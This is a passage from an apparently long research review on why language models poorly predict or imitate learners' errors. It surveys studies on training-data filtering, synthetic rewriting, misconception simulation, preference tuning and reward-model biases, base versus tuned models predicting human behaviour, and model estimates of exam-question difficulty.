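Filters also respond to tone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Across three such classifiers, between 5% and 7% of pages went from a score of two or less to passing a cut-off of three. These results suggest that filters put a learner's correct but halting explanation at a disadvantage.

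Other developers' rules work in the same direction:

- *TBDFiltering* (2026) includes a prompt that rates text as low quality for numerous spelling and grammar errors or incoherent sentences.
- The makers of Solar Open, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), kept only the top 50% of documents by educational score in one late phase of training and the top 35% in the next.
- *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) describes a small corpus that includes transcripts of parents talking with children, from which the researchers dropped every utterance shorter than seven words. "Two atoms" and "Let's get the second hint" would both have gone.

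Developers filter training text because it raises test scores. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a model trained on the pages that a German educational filter had rejected did worse on German tasks than models trained on higher-scoring text. But a model trained on rejected pages could be worse at mathematics and still be better at predicting what a struggling pupil will write, and benchmarks that score only correct answers would not measure that improvement.

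### Forum threads turned into flashcards

Developers now rewrite text as well as select it. About 58% of the 100 billion tokens in the later part of Olmo 3's base training come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic.

Reddit is an example of how this affects beginners' writing. *Dolma* (2024) lists social media among the sources of an earlier corpus from the same institute. Olmo 3's general pre-training mix has no such entry, though it presumably includes some forum pages along with the rest of the web. Reddit is named only in the later stage, as the source of 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards. The developers picked out forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini turn each post and comment into a multiple-choice question with its answer. Someone's muddled question about osmosis would become a clear quiz question, with wrong options that the model chose.

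The developers treated code similarly. They took Python files from GitHub, removed those with syntax errors, filtered the rest with an automatic style checker, and had a model rewrite what was left, first for style and then to improve the code itself. This produced 10 billion tokens of the later mix. A beginner's program that runs but does the wrong thing might pass the filters, but it probably wouldn't survive the rewriting.

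*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) goes further, with a prompt that turns any document into a Wikipedia-style article "regardless of its original content or formatting". Another of its prompts instructs a model to insert the unstated reasoning between one part of a document and the next. That could restore some of the steps that experts leave out. However, the prompt specifies concise, declarative derivations in which every word is informative, and beginners rarely think that way.

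Some synthetic data does contain mistakes. Olmo 3's developers annotated mathematics and programming problems with notes that included "common pitfalls", then had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out reasoning for tasks such as debugging a program. A model can learn from this that solvers go wrong and backtrack. But if a language model generated the pitfalls, any blind spot it has about what people get wrong passes to the model trained on them.

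### Beginners in the corpus, and books about them

Plenty of beginner writing probably survives all this. On forums, many people explain what they tried and where they got stuck. Students post essays and upload coursework to GitHub. Code from GitHub makes up 409 billion tokens of Olmo 3's general pre-training data.

Models can also learn about beginners from text by people who study them. ProgMiscon, a public catalogue of programming misconceptions, has 30 entries on Python, including the belief that a condition with "and" or "or" always evaluates both sides. Python stops as soon as the left side determines the result. Research papers and teachers' guides describe many more misconceptions, and educational filters should tend to keep these documents. In Wettig and colleagues' data, filtering with FineWeb-Edu raises the share of pages about education and jobs from 5.5% to 8.7%.

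Text written by experts can therefore still describe how beginners think. Nathan and Koedinger are experts, and a model trained on their papers has the example of the student who adds 6 and 66 before multiplying in its training text. Such descriptions usually don't show how common an error is. A catalogue can explain a faulty rule clearly without recording how many students hold it, at what age, or what they say while applying it.

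### Do models favour the wrong answers that students choose?

In February 2025 Naiming Liu, Shashank Sonkar and Richard Baraniuk used 3,202 multiple-choice questions to compare the probability language models assigned to each wrong answer with the number of real students who had picked it. The correlations were moderate, with models tending to assign higher probabilities to the wrong answers that more students chose.

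When the models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the wrong answer that students chose most often. This held for small and large models alike, so the greater competence that usually comes with size did not remove the pattern.

The study's moderate correlation leaves much of the students' behaviour unexplained, but a model that had learned nothing relevant would not produce it. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the study as showing that models' errors do not align with students' errors.

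A model could still assign a high probability to a popular wrong answer without any knowledge of students. Students may choose that answer because it looks like the right one or reuses a number from the question, and a model might assign it a high probability for the same reason. The test is also easier than a teacher's job, because the question writers had already thought of the errors and the model only had to weigh them.

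### Writing the wrong answers from scratch

In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, without that help. They gave the models 429 school mathematics questions and asked for three distractors for each question. They then examined 240 records of the models' written reasoning.

The models usually solved the problem before proposing any distractors. DeepSeek wrote out a full solution first in 92.5% of the records, and GLM did so in 97.8%. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model then went back and put an error into a particular step. For example, a model working this way on 1/3 ÷ 1/2 would find 2/3, then consider a student who forgets to invert the second fraction and gets 1/6. Guides for test writers recommend much the same procedure. Only about 3% of records showed a model just changing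 how the right answer looked.

With reasoning, DeepSeek and GLM each reproduced 52% of the distractors that human experts had written for the same questions. Without reasoning, DeepSeek reproduced 34% and GLM 42%. DeepSeek also offered the correct answer as a "wrong" option about 0.39 times per question without reasoning, compared with 0.02 times with it, since a model has trouble avoiding a right answer it hasn't worked out.

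To explain the other 48%, Zengaffinen and colleagues tested the stages separately. DeepSeek could usually carry out an error once it was described. When they described a specific error and told the model to answer as a student who makes it, 92% of the answers were consistent with the description. They attributed more of the problem to two other stages.

One is finding the correct solution. Supplying the right answer in the prompt raised the match with human distractors from 0.52 to 0.56, which the paper reports as a significant improvement. A prompt that spelled out the whole procedure raised it to 0.55, which the paper reports as no significant difference. The two results differ by only 0.01, so they are weak evidence for a diagnosis.

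The other is choosing among candidates, which looks more like an expert blind spot. On 15 questions that the researchers read closely, DeepSeek considered an average of 12.6 possible student solutions before choosing three. On 30 questions with poor results, models threw out about one wrong answer per question that fitted a plausible error. So the models can produce many possible mistakes but don't reliably pick the ones that matter.

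It is hard to tell from this study how unreliable the models are, because it compares them with test writers, who may have blind spots too, and not with students. When DeepSeek received a description of the error, 92% of its answers were reasonable consequences of that error, but only 62% matched a distractor listed for it.

A teacher thinking about a student also solves the problem first, and a model can do the same when it has to speak as the student. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave a model a problem and a student's wrong answer, and told it to reason like a confident seventh-grader who commits to a flawed method from the start. In one kind of failure, the model reached the correct result, as an expert would, and then added a step to force the wrong answer.

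### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Yeltekin's experiment comes closest to separating the two. Claude Fable 5 wrote 60 questions about what short programs print, two for each of ProgMiscon's 30 Python misconceptions, and Yeltekin gave them to 13 models. In one task, a model saw a question with a wrong answer and had to describe the misconception behind it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 86.7% of the time, and 96.7% when it could choose from a list of all 30 misconceptions. In another task, Yeltekin told the model to answer as someone with the misconception would, and Opus 5 did so on 96.7% of questions.

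The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 did worse but still fairly well, even though its training text had gone through all the filtering and rewriting described above. It described the misconception correctly in 68.3% of cases and gave answers consistent with it in 76.7%.

The most telling comparison is between two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, both with 30 billion parameters and both able to solve nearly all the questions correctly. When told to hold the misconception, the general model gave the expected wrong answer 86.7% of the time. The coding version did so only 45% of the time and mostly gave the right answer instead. Its written reasoning starts with the misconception and then switches to solving the problem. The prompt described the misconception, so the model had the information but did not keep using it.

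Yeltekin blames training on large amounts of correct code. In this version of the text hypothesis, correct examples would do harm by strengthening a habit rather than by crowding out knowledge. The evidence is uneven, since among the smallest models Yeltekin tested, the coding version followed the misconception more often than the general one (53.4% against 38.3%). Specialised models can also differ from general ones in their post-training.

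The results also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because half the questions were true-or-false, where any wrong answer counts as following the misconception. No students took the test, so it measures whether models can recognise and apply a known misconception, but not whether they know how common it is.

These studies suggest that for well-documented errors, the gap arises mostly because models don't use knowledge they have. Models can name such errors, reproduce them when told to, and assign higher probability to popular wrong answers than to unpopular ones. Knowledge is more likely to be missing where there is little text, such as on how often a given group of learners makes each error and what a beginner says halfway through a problem. The models in Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk's study had still learned something about how common errors are, though the source is unclear.

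Researchers could settle more of this question by pre-training several models on data that differs only in its share of beginner text, then testing how well each model predicts learners' errors. No study appears to have done this. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models pick up misconceptions, but during training that follows pre-training.

Wettig and colleagues had most of the setup needed to test the text hypothesis. They trained 512 small models on different random mixtures of the 24 formats, so the share of comment sections and forums varied between models. But they scored the models only on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense, where the aim is to give the right answer. Models that small might be too weak to show much about misconceptions, but the same design with larger models and a set of real students' wrong answers would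 test the hypothesis directly.

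## What tuning for highly rated answers changes

Models can describe and reproduce many common errors, yet some revert to the right answer while playing someone who gets it wrong. The second half of the hypothesis is that tuning causes this. The mathematics of preference tuning shows how raters' choices could make replies like a beginner's rarer, but it also shows a gap in the argument.

### How a rating changes a probability

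To tune a model on raters' choices between responses, developers first give each response a reward, a number chosen so that differences in reward fit those choices. The usual formula has the same shape as the Rasch model:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, raters pick A about 88% of the time.

Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

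average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the responses the tuned model gives, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty keeps the model from abandoning everything it learned earlier in pursuit of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

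The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be divided by their sum to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every response, and rearranging gives the formula.

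Suppose a model playing a chemistry student has only two possible lines, a hesitant, wrong one with a starting probability of 0.6 and a polished, correct one with 0.4. Raters score the polished line 2 points higher. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the polished line's 0.4 by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 2.96. The hesitant line keeps its 0.6. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives the polished line a new probability of 0.83. At β = 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the original model is halved, so the multiplier is exp(4), or 54.6, and the polished line's probability rises to 0.97.

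The formula multiplies each line's starting probability by a positive number, so the hesitant line's probability never quite reaches zero. This also means that a line that starts at zero stays there, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. In theory, then, preference tuning can't teach a model a new beginner's error or completely erase an existing one. In practice, a rare response can nearly disappear, which the same paper calls "preference collapse" and reports in experiments with two small models.

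Preference tuning normally starts from a model that has already learned to reproduce example responses, so the "old" probability is usually that model's, not the base model's. This earlier training may have made the hesitant line rare before raters compared any responses.

### Would a rater mark down a good impression of a student?

The example assumes that raters prefer the polished line, which is probably true when someone has asked a chemistry question. But a rater judging how well a model imitates a student might well reward the hesitant line. If the hesitant line scored 2 points higher than the polished one, its probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.92 at β = 1.

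The formula applies to each prompt separately, so ideal training would make beginner errors rarer where users want an answer and more common where they want the model to imitate a student. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

So preference tuning harms student simulation only if habits carry over from ordinary prompts to role-play. This is plausible, since a model uses the same parameters for both, and developers may collect few comparisons between imitations of students. In the chemistry experiment, GPT-4.1 gave a full solution when asked for a hint, as this account would predict. But Claude Opus 5 nearly always stuck to a stated misconception in Yeltekin's experiment, so carry-over isn't inevitable.

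### Lists, jargon and confidence

Studies of what raters prefer mostly use ordinary prompts. They can show which habits a model might carry over, but not whether it does.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a dataset that developers use to train open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

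Reward models can exaggerate such preferences. The researchers rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Three people chose between the responses in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Across five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with the human choices and 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

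The jargon result is the closest to an expert blind spot, because experts tend to use technical vocabulary. A model tuned with one of these reward models could use more jargon than the raters wanted, partly because the reward model imitates their judgement imperfectly.

Reward models can also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the researchers added the hedge to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Beginners often hedge, with good reason, so this bias discourages a language model from sounding like one.

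The effect on length is less clear. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among those raters prefer. However, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the opposite bias. A student's "Two atoms" might therefore not score lower for being short. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting for length can make tuning increase other features instead, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. If so, a developer who stops a model from rambling could make it sound even less like an unsure student. *BiasReducer* (2026) still tests reward models for biases towards length, formatting and confidence, so developers have evidently not eliminated them.

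### Familiar phrasing

Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

reward = real quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

A positive α means that raters give extra credit to responses that are likely under a base model. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The likelier response tended to score higher for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another.

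Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar wording may also be clearer, and a rater who rewards clarity isn't biased, so the estimate of bias could be too high.

Putting this reward into the tuning formula raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good responses, the likely ones become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model is playing pupils who get 52 − 27 wrong, and it gives 35 as the answer in 60% of cases, 26 in 30% and 79 in 10%. If α and β are both 0.5, the power is 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling to total 100%.

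In this invented example, typicality bias has made the most common error more frequent. The bias makes beginners' errors less likely overall only where the familiar continuation is correct, as it usually is after an ordinary question. In role-play, it could cause a different problem by producing a class in which nearly every struggling pupil makes the same mistake.

### Predicting 208,021 people

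*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing base models with their tuned versions on records of what people did. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, people saw real and invented compound words, such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it did not.

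The measure is the penalty used in pre-training, applied only to the participant's responses, so a lower score means a closer match. In the terms used for student simulation, the model is playing a person, since nobody asks it for an estimate. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of about 21%.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on participants held out for testing. They measured the difference between each base model and its tuned version with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the values. The base models matched people more closely in almost every comparison. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

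These effects are impressively consistent but small, since 0.2 is the usual threshold for "small". If the distributions are bell-shaped, a d of 0.11 means that a random penalty from the tuned model would exceed one from the base model about 53% of the time.

The gap has grown in recent Qwen models:

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
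| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Qwen's base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap may have widened only because the tuned models improved less than the base models did. The trend is still surprising if Qwen's developers, like Olmo's, now include instruction data late in base training, because that should make base and tuned models more alike.

### Is the tuned model just too sure of itself?

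One harmless explanation is that tuning makes models more confident without changing which option they predict. Suppose 70% of participants choose option A. A base model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while a tuned model that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39. Both rank A first, so they would be equally accurate at guessing what each person chose.

Binz and colleagues therefore also scored accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices, and tuned models were less accurate too. Greater certainty may partly explain the tuned models' worse scores, but tuning also changes which response the models assign the highest probability.

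The format of the prompt doesn't explain the gap either. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. The researchers left the template out of the main comparison because even the tuned models did better without it.

The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If they are right, the same should happen to a pupil's faulty subtraction rule. But Psych-201 provides little evidence about pupils. The newly added experiments are mostly gambles, economic games, word judgements and tasks in which people learn which option pays best. Some involve children, but hardly any are about learning a school subject. Someone who keeps choosing the worse of two slot machines may be exploring or unlucky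 rather than acting on a misconception.

### Describing the person, and training on people

Researchers often try to make a model respond more like a human by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. This barely changed how well models predicted that person's behaviour. The effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and tuned models, and stayed near zero even in experiments on development, where age does affect behaviour.

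This result is strong evidence against describing individuals by their demographics, but weaker evidence about personas in general. The transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, and after fifty choices, their age may add little. "Age 9" is also a much vaguer description than "always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger".

Fine-tuning a language model on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset helped more. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people better on tasks that were not in its training data, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. That gain is about twice the size of the losses from instruction tuning and reasoning training, though the standard error leaves its size uncertain.

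Centaur's extra training is also a kind of post-training. Its results therefore suggest that the damage comes from what developers train models to do, and that training for a different goal can make models more like people.

### When textbook answers help

Tuning can make a model worse at predicting what people do, though it does not always. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions from games of several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. They measured how well the probabilities a model gave to moves such as "accept" and "reject" correlated with what players did. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to act as a naive player did not help the tuned ones, which did worse in 104 of 109 comparisons.

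The result reversed in single-round games, where tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons. They also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two lotteries. Even in the longer games, they did better in the first round, and did worse only once the players had a history with each other.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to tuned models predicting what people ought to do. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the game theory solution in which no player gains by switching alone. People's choices also matched the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62, so predictions closer to it were more accurate. After a few rounds, people retaliate and hold grudges, which game theory describes less well.

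If the same holds in schools, tuned models should predict pupils' answers well on questions that most pupils get right, and badly on those where a misconception is common. A model could then look accurate on a whole test while mispredicting answers to the questions a teacher most needs help with. Nobody has shown this with the game data.

The lottery result also seems to conflict with Psych-201, where tuned models did worse in every domain, including risky choices, but whether a model counts as less human-like depends partly on the measure. Shapira and colleagues correlated a model's probability for each lottery with the share of people who chose it, which does not penalize a model for being too extreme overall. Psych-201 scores each choice individually, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

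### Playing a survey respondent and predicting one

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared playing a survey respondent with predicting survey results in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They used 59 questions about economic opinions from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and three pairs of base and tuned models. To test playing, they had a model give interview answers as a respondent, and a second model sorted those answers into the survey's four options. To test predicting, they asked a model directly for the percentage of people who chose each option.

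The table gives the average error, which is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. If 70% of people chose an option but only 50% of simulated respondents did, and the other 20% all chose one other option instead, the error is 0.20.

| Model | Playing: base | Playing: tuned | Predicting: base | Predicting: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
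| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

In every pair, the base model was better at playing respondents than its tuned version, but the tuned model was better at predicting them in two pairs and did about as well in the smallest pair.

The base models were still not very good at playing people. Their error was about the same as the 0.271 that spreading answers evenly over the four options would give. They clearly beat an even spread on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. The tuned models' answers were much more alike, even with the randomness turned up to encourage variety. Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. A tuned model that exaggerated weak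 students in the same way would make them seem weaker than they are.

These results complicate the tuning hypothesis. The expert blind spot is a misjudgement, and tuning mostly helped on the predicting task, which is the closest of these tasks to making a judgement. Tuning made models worse when they had to speak as someone else. It could therefore explain why an assistant is poor at playing a pupil, but it is unlikely to explain why the assistant misjudges how hard a question is. However, the results cover only three pairs of models, and they concern opinions about the economy, which are very different from fractions.

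A smaller result comes from people asking for help, which is at least closer to what students do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real chatbot users working on code or writing. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 for code and 0.020 for writing, while the best general-purpose model differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466 on the same scale. In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of a small Qwen model came closer to real users than its tuned version did.

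### Which stage does the damage?

Most of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished assistant. They can't show whether raters' preferences cause the difference, because the assistant has usually also learned from example responses and often from tasks with checkable answers. The d of 0.14 for reasoning models is a reason to doubt that ratings are the whole cause, since reasoning training mainly rewards correct answers, but those models have usually gone through other kinds of tuning too.

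*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including intermediate ones. Each version responded 16 times to each prompt, and the study measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in this variety over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety. "Think" is the version trained to reason at length, and "Instruct" is the one trained to answer directly.

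| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most variety in supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't involve comparing answers. Think's examples at this stage all came from two other language models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely reason its variety fell so steeply. Preference tuning had a sizeable effect only on Instruct, though it might have affected Think more if there had been more variety left to remove.

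A model could give 16 different answers that no student would ever give, so variety doesn't show that a model answers like people do. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which samples from each stage of an earlier Olmo model, is also about variety. But if likeness to people falls at the same point in training as variety does, "tuning for highly rated answers" is a misleading name for the cause. The main cause would be copying polished examples, and developers could change that by choosing different examples, without changing the ratings.

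Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the finished Think model in 93%. On mathematics problems, the drop in variety among correct answers alone was 57 to 64% as large as the overall drop, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the rest to the removal of errors. Most users want training to remove errors, but some of those errors might be useful to someone simulating a class. The researchers used ordinary prompts, however, and did not check whether the base model's errors resembled children's.

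Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so rewarding correct answers might do little harm by itself. But their accuracy on GSM8K was only 50 to 61%, hardly different from the base model's, so we can't tell from them whether competence itself pushes out a beginner's mistakes.

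## How models perform when they play or predict a student

Arguments about training can suggest why a model might misjudge beginners, but measuring how badly it does so requires records of real learners. In their chemistry study, Borchers and colleagues used the same records to test how well GPT-4.1 could play a student thinking aloud and how well it could predict whether that student would get the next step right.

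### Ten students thinking aloud

The ten students came from two universities, and nine were undergraduates. They rated their experience with stoichiometry at 3.4 out of 5 on average, so they weren't complete beginners. Each worked through problems in a tutoring program, which graded the response that followed each of the 630 utterances.

Borchers and colleagues gave the model either a simple or an extended context. The simple context contained only the student's previous utterance. The extended context added the problem, what the student had already entered, which box they were filling in and the tutor's feedback.

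To compare the model's line with what the student really said next, the researchers used a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of each list. The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

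GPT-4.1's lines had an average similarity to the students' lines of 0.16 with the simple context and 0.19 with the extended one, a statistically reliable but tiny increase.

The researchers also measured coherence, or how closely a line follows what came before it. They calculated how similar the student's next utterance was to the context, then subtracted the same measure for the model's line. The result was −0.22 for the simple context and −0.44 for the extended one, which means the model stayed much closer to the preceding text than students did, and the gap doubled with the longer context. The model's lines were also far longer than the students'. WizardLM-2, the smaller open model, gave similar results.

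The low similarity scores and high coherence scores may partly reflect the length of the models' answers. A student's answer of "two atoms" and a model's paragraph about glucose will rarely have similar embeddings, even if the student was thinking exactly what the paragraph spells out. A model that restates the problem before solving it will score as very coherent because the extended context includes the problem statement. Restating the problem is unlike a student, but it is a simpler fault than being unable to follow a beginner's reasoning, and a ten-word limit might remove much of it.

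The similarity of 0.16 also has no human benchmark. The model would be doing almost as well as anyone could if two students at the same step typically said things with a similarity of 0.2, but badly if that figure were 0.6.

### Forecasting the next step

For the prediction task, each model was given the same two kinds of context and estimated how likely the student was to get the next step right. In a separate run, it could answer only yes or no. The students got about 36% of steps right. The table shows the models' predicted success rates.

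| Model and type of forecast | Simple context | Extended context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, probability | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, yes or no | 42% | 56% |
| WizardLM-2, probability | 82% | 91% |
| WizardLM-2, yes or no | 88% | 74% |

Every forecast was too optimistic, and more context increased the overestimate in three of the four comparisons. The exception was WizardLM-2's yes-or-no forecasts, which were already extremely optimistic without it.

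The size of the overestimate depends heavily on how the researchers asked for predictions. With the simple context, GPT-4.1's calibration bias was 0.33 when it gave probabilities and 0.06 when it answered yes or no. Its yes-or-no answers were nearly right on average, but they were no better than its probabilities at identifying which steps students would get right.

Borchers and colleagues measured this ability to tell steps apart with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen step the student got right had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen one they got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4.1's probabilities scored 0.53 with the simple context and 0.57 with the extended one. Its yes-or-no forecasts were correct 54% of the time with the simple context and 52.5% with the extended one. Always predicting failure would have been correct about 64% of the time.

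GPT-4.1's forecasts were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.77 between two runs of the same prompt. But students were hardly more likely to succeed on the steps where it predicted success than on other steps.

GPT-4.1 may have overestimated these students because nothing in the prompt revealed that they failed almost two-thirds of steps. A teacher who had never met them might also have guessed too high, but no teacher made the same forecasts, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-4.1 was worse than a person. A developer could also correct the average by subtracting a constant from every forecast. GPT-4.1 was also poor at distinguishing the steps students would pass from those they would fail. This is more serious, because a tutor needs to know where a student will go wrong, and subtracting a constant doesn't help with that.

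The reason more context would make a forecast worse is less clear. Once the model has the whole problem, it can work out the step itself, and it may then project its own success onto the student. A longer record of work might also make a student look more competent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also has a small sample, with only ten students. Each student contributed many steps, so one unusually weak or quiet student affects dozens of records. All the problems were in one area of chemistry. The researchers kept the prompts minimal to observe the model's default behaviour, so the results don't show how well it could do with better instructions.

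### Rating exam questions

Li and colleagues tested prediction on a much larger scale, with 21 language models and 4,183 questions. The questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading-and-writing and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Real test-takers had already tried the questions, including more than 300 medical students for each USMLE question. For the SAT, difficulty is published only as easy, medium or hard.

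Each model received a question with its correct answer and rated the question's difficulty. The table shows the rank correlation between the ratings and the real difficulty for five of the models, and the average for all 21.

| Model | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
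| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Knowing the subject clearly helps up to a point, since the ratings of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, were almost unrelated to the questions' real difficulty. But GPT-5 judged difficulty less accurately overall than the older GPT-4.1, even though it answered more of the questions correctly. On SAT mathematics, only the two Llama 2 models ranked the questions worse than GPT-5. This resembles Hinds's suggestion that people of intermediate skill may be the best judges of novices. The medical exam doesn't fit that pattern, because GPT-5 had the highest correlation with real difficulty of any model there.

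The advanced models' ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale, while the real difficulties were spread widely. This is a separate problem from getting the order wrong.

The models agreed with each other more than with the test-takers, and the stronger models agreed with each other most. Their errors are therefore partly shared, and averaging many models' ratings won't remove the shared part. Combining the best models raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but each model added after the 14th lowered it. On the medical exam, adding weaker models lowered the correlation immediately.

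### Why a strong solver's own mistakes reveal little

A researcher could ignore a model's ratings and look instead at which questions it gets wrong. The Rasch model shows why this works badly for a strong solver. Take an easier question of difficulty −1 and a harder one of difficulty 1:

| Test-taker's ability | Chance of solving the easier question | Chance of solving the harder question | Gap |
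|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

If a few dozen people of ability 0 try both questions, their results will almost certainly show which is harder. A model of ability 4 will get both right about 95% of the time, so although the harder question is still harder for the model, it would take hundreds of answers to see the difference.

Li and colleagues found roughly this on the medical exam. Of the third of the questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by more than nine in ten models. The figure for all the medical questions was 75.6%, so a question that was hard for people was only slightly less likely than average to be easy for models. On the other three exams, between 22% and 32% of the hardest third were this easy for models.

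When the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the 21 models' answers, the resulting difficulties correlated with human difficulty at 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. The correlation averaged 0.28 across the four exams, the same as for the average model's explicit ratings. The researchers call the result even worse than the explicit ratings, which is true when it is compared with the best models' ratings but not with the average model's.

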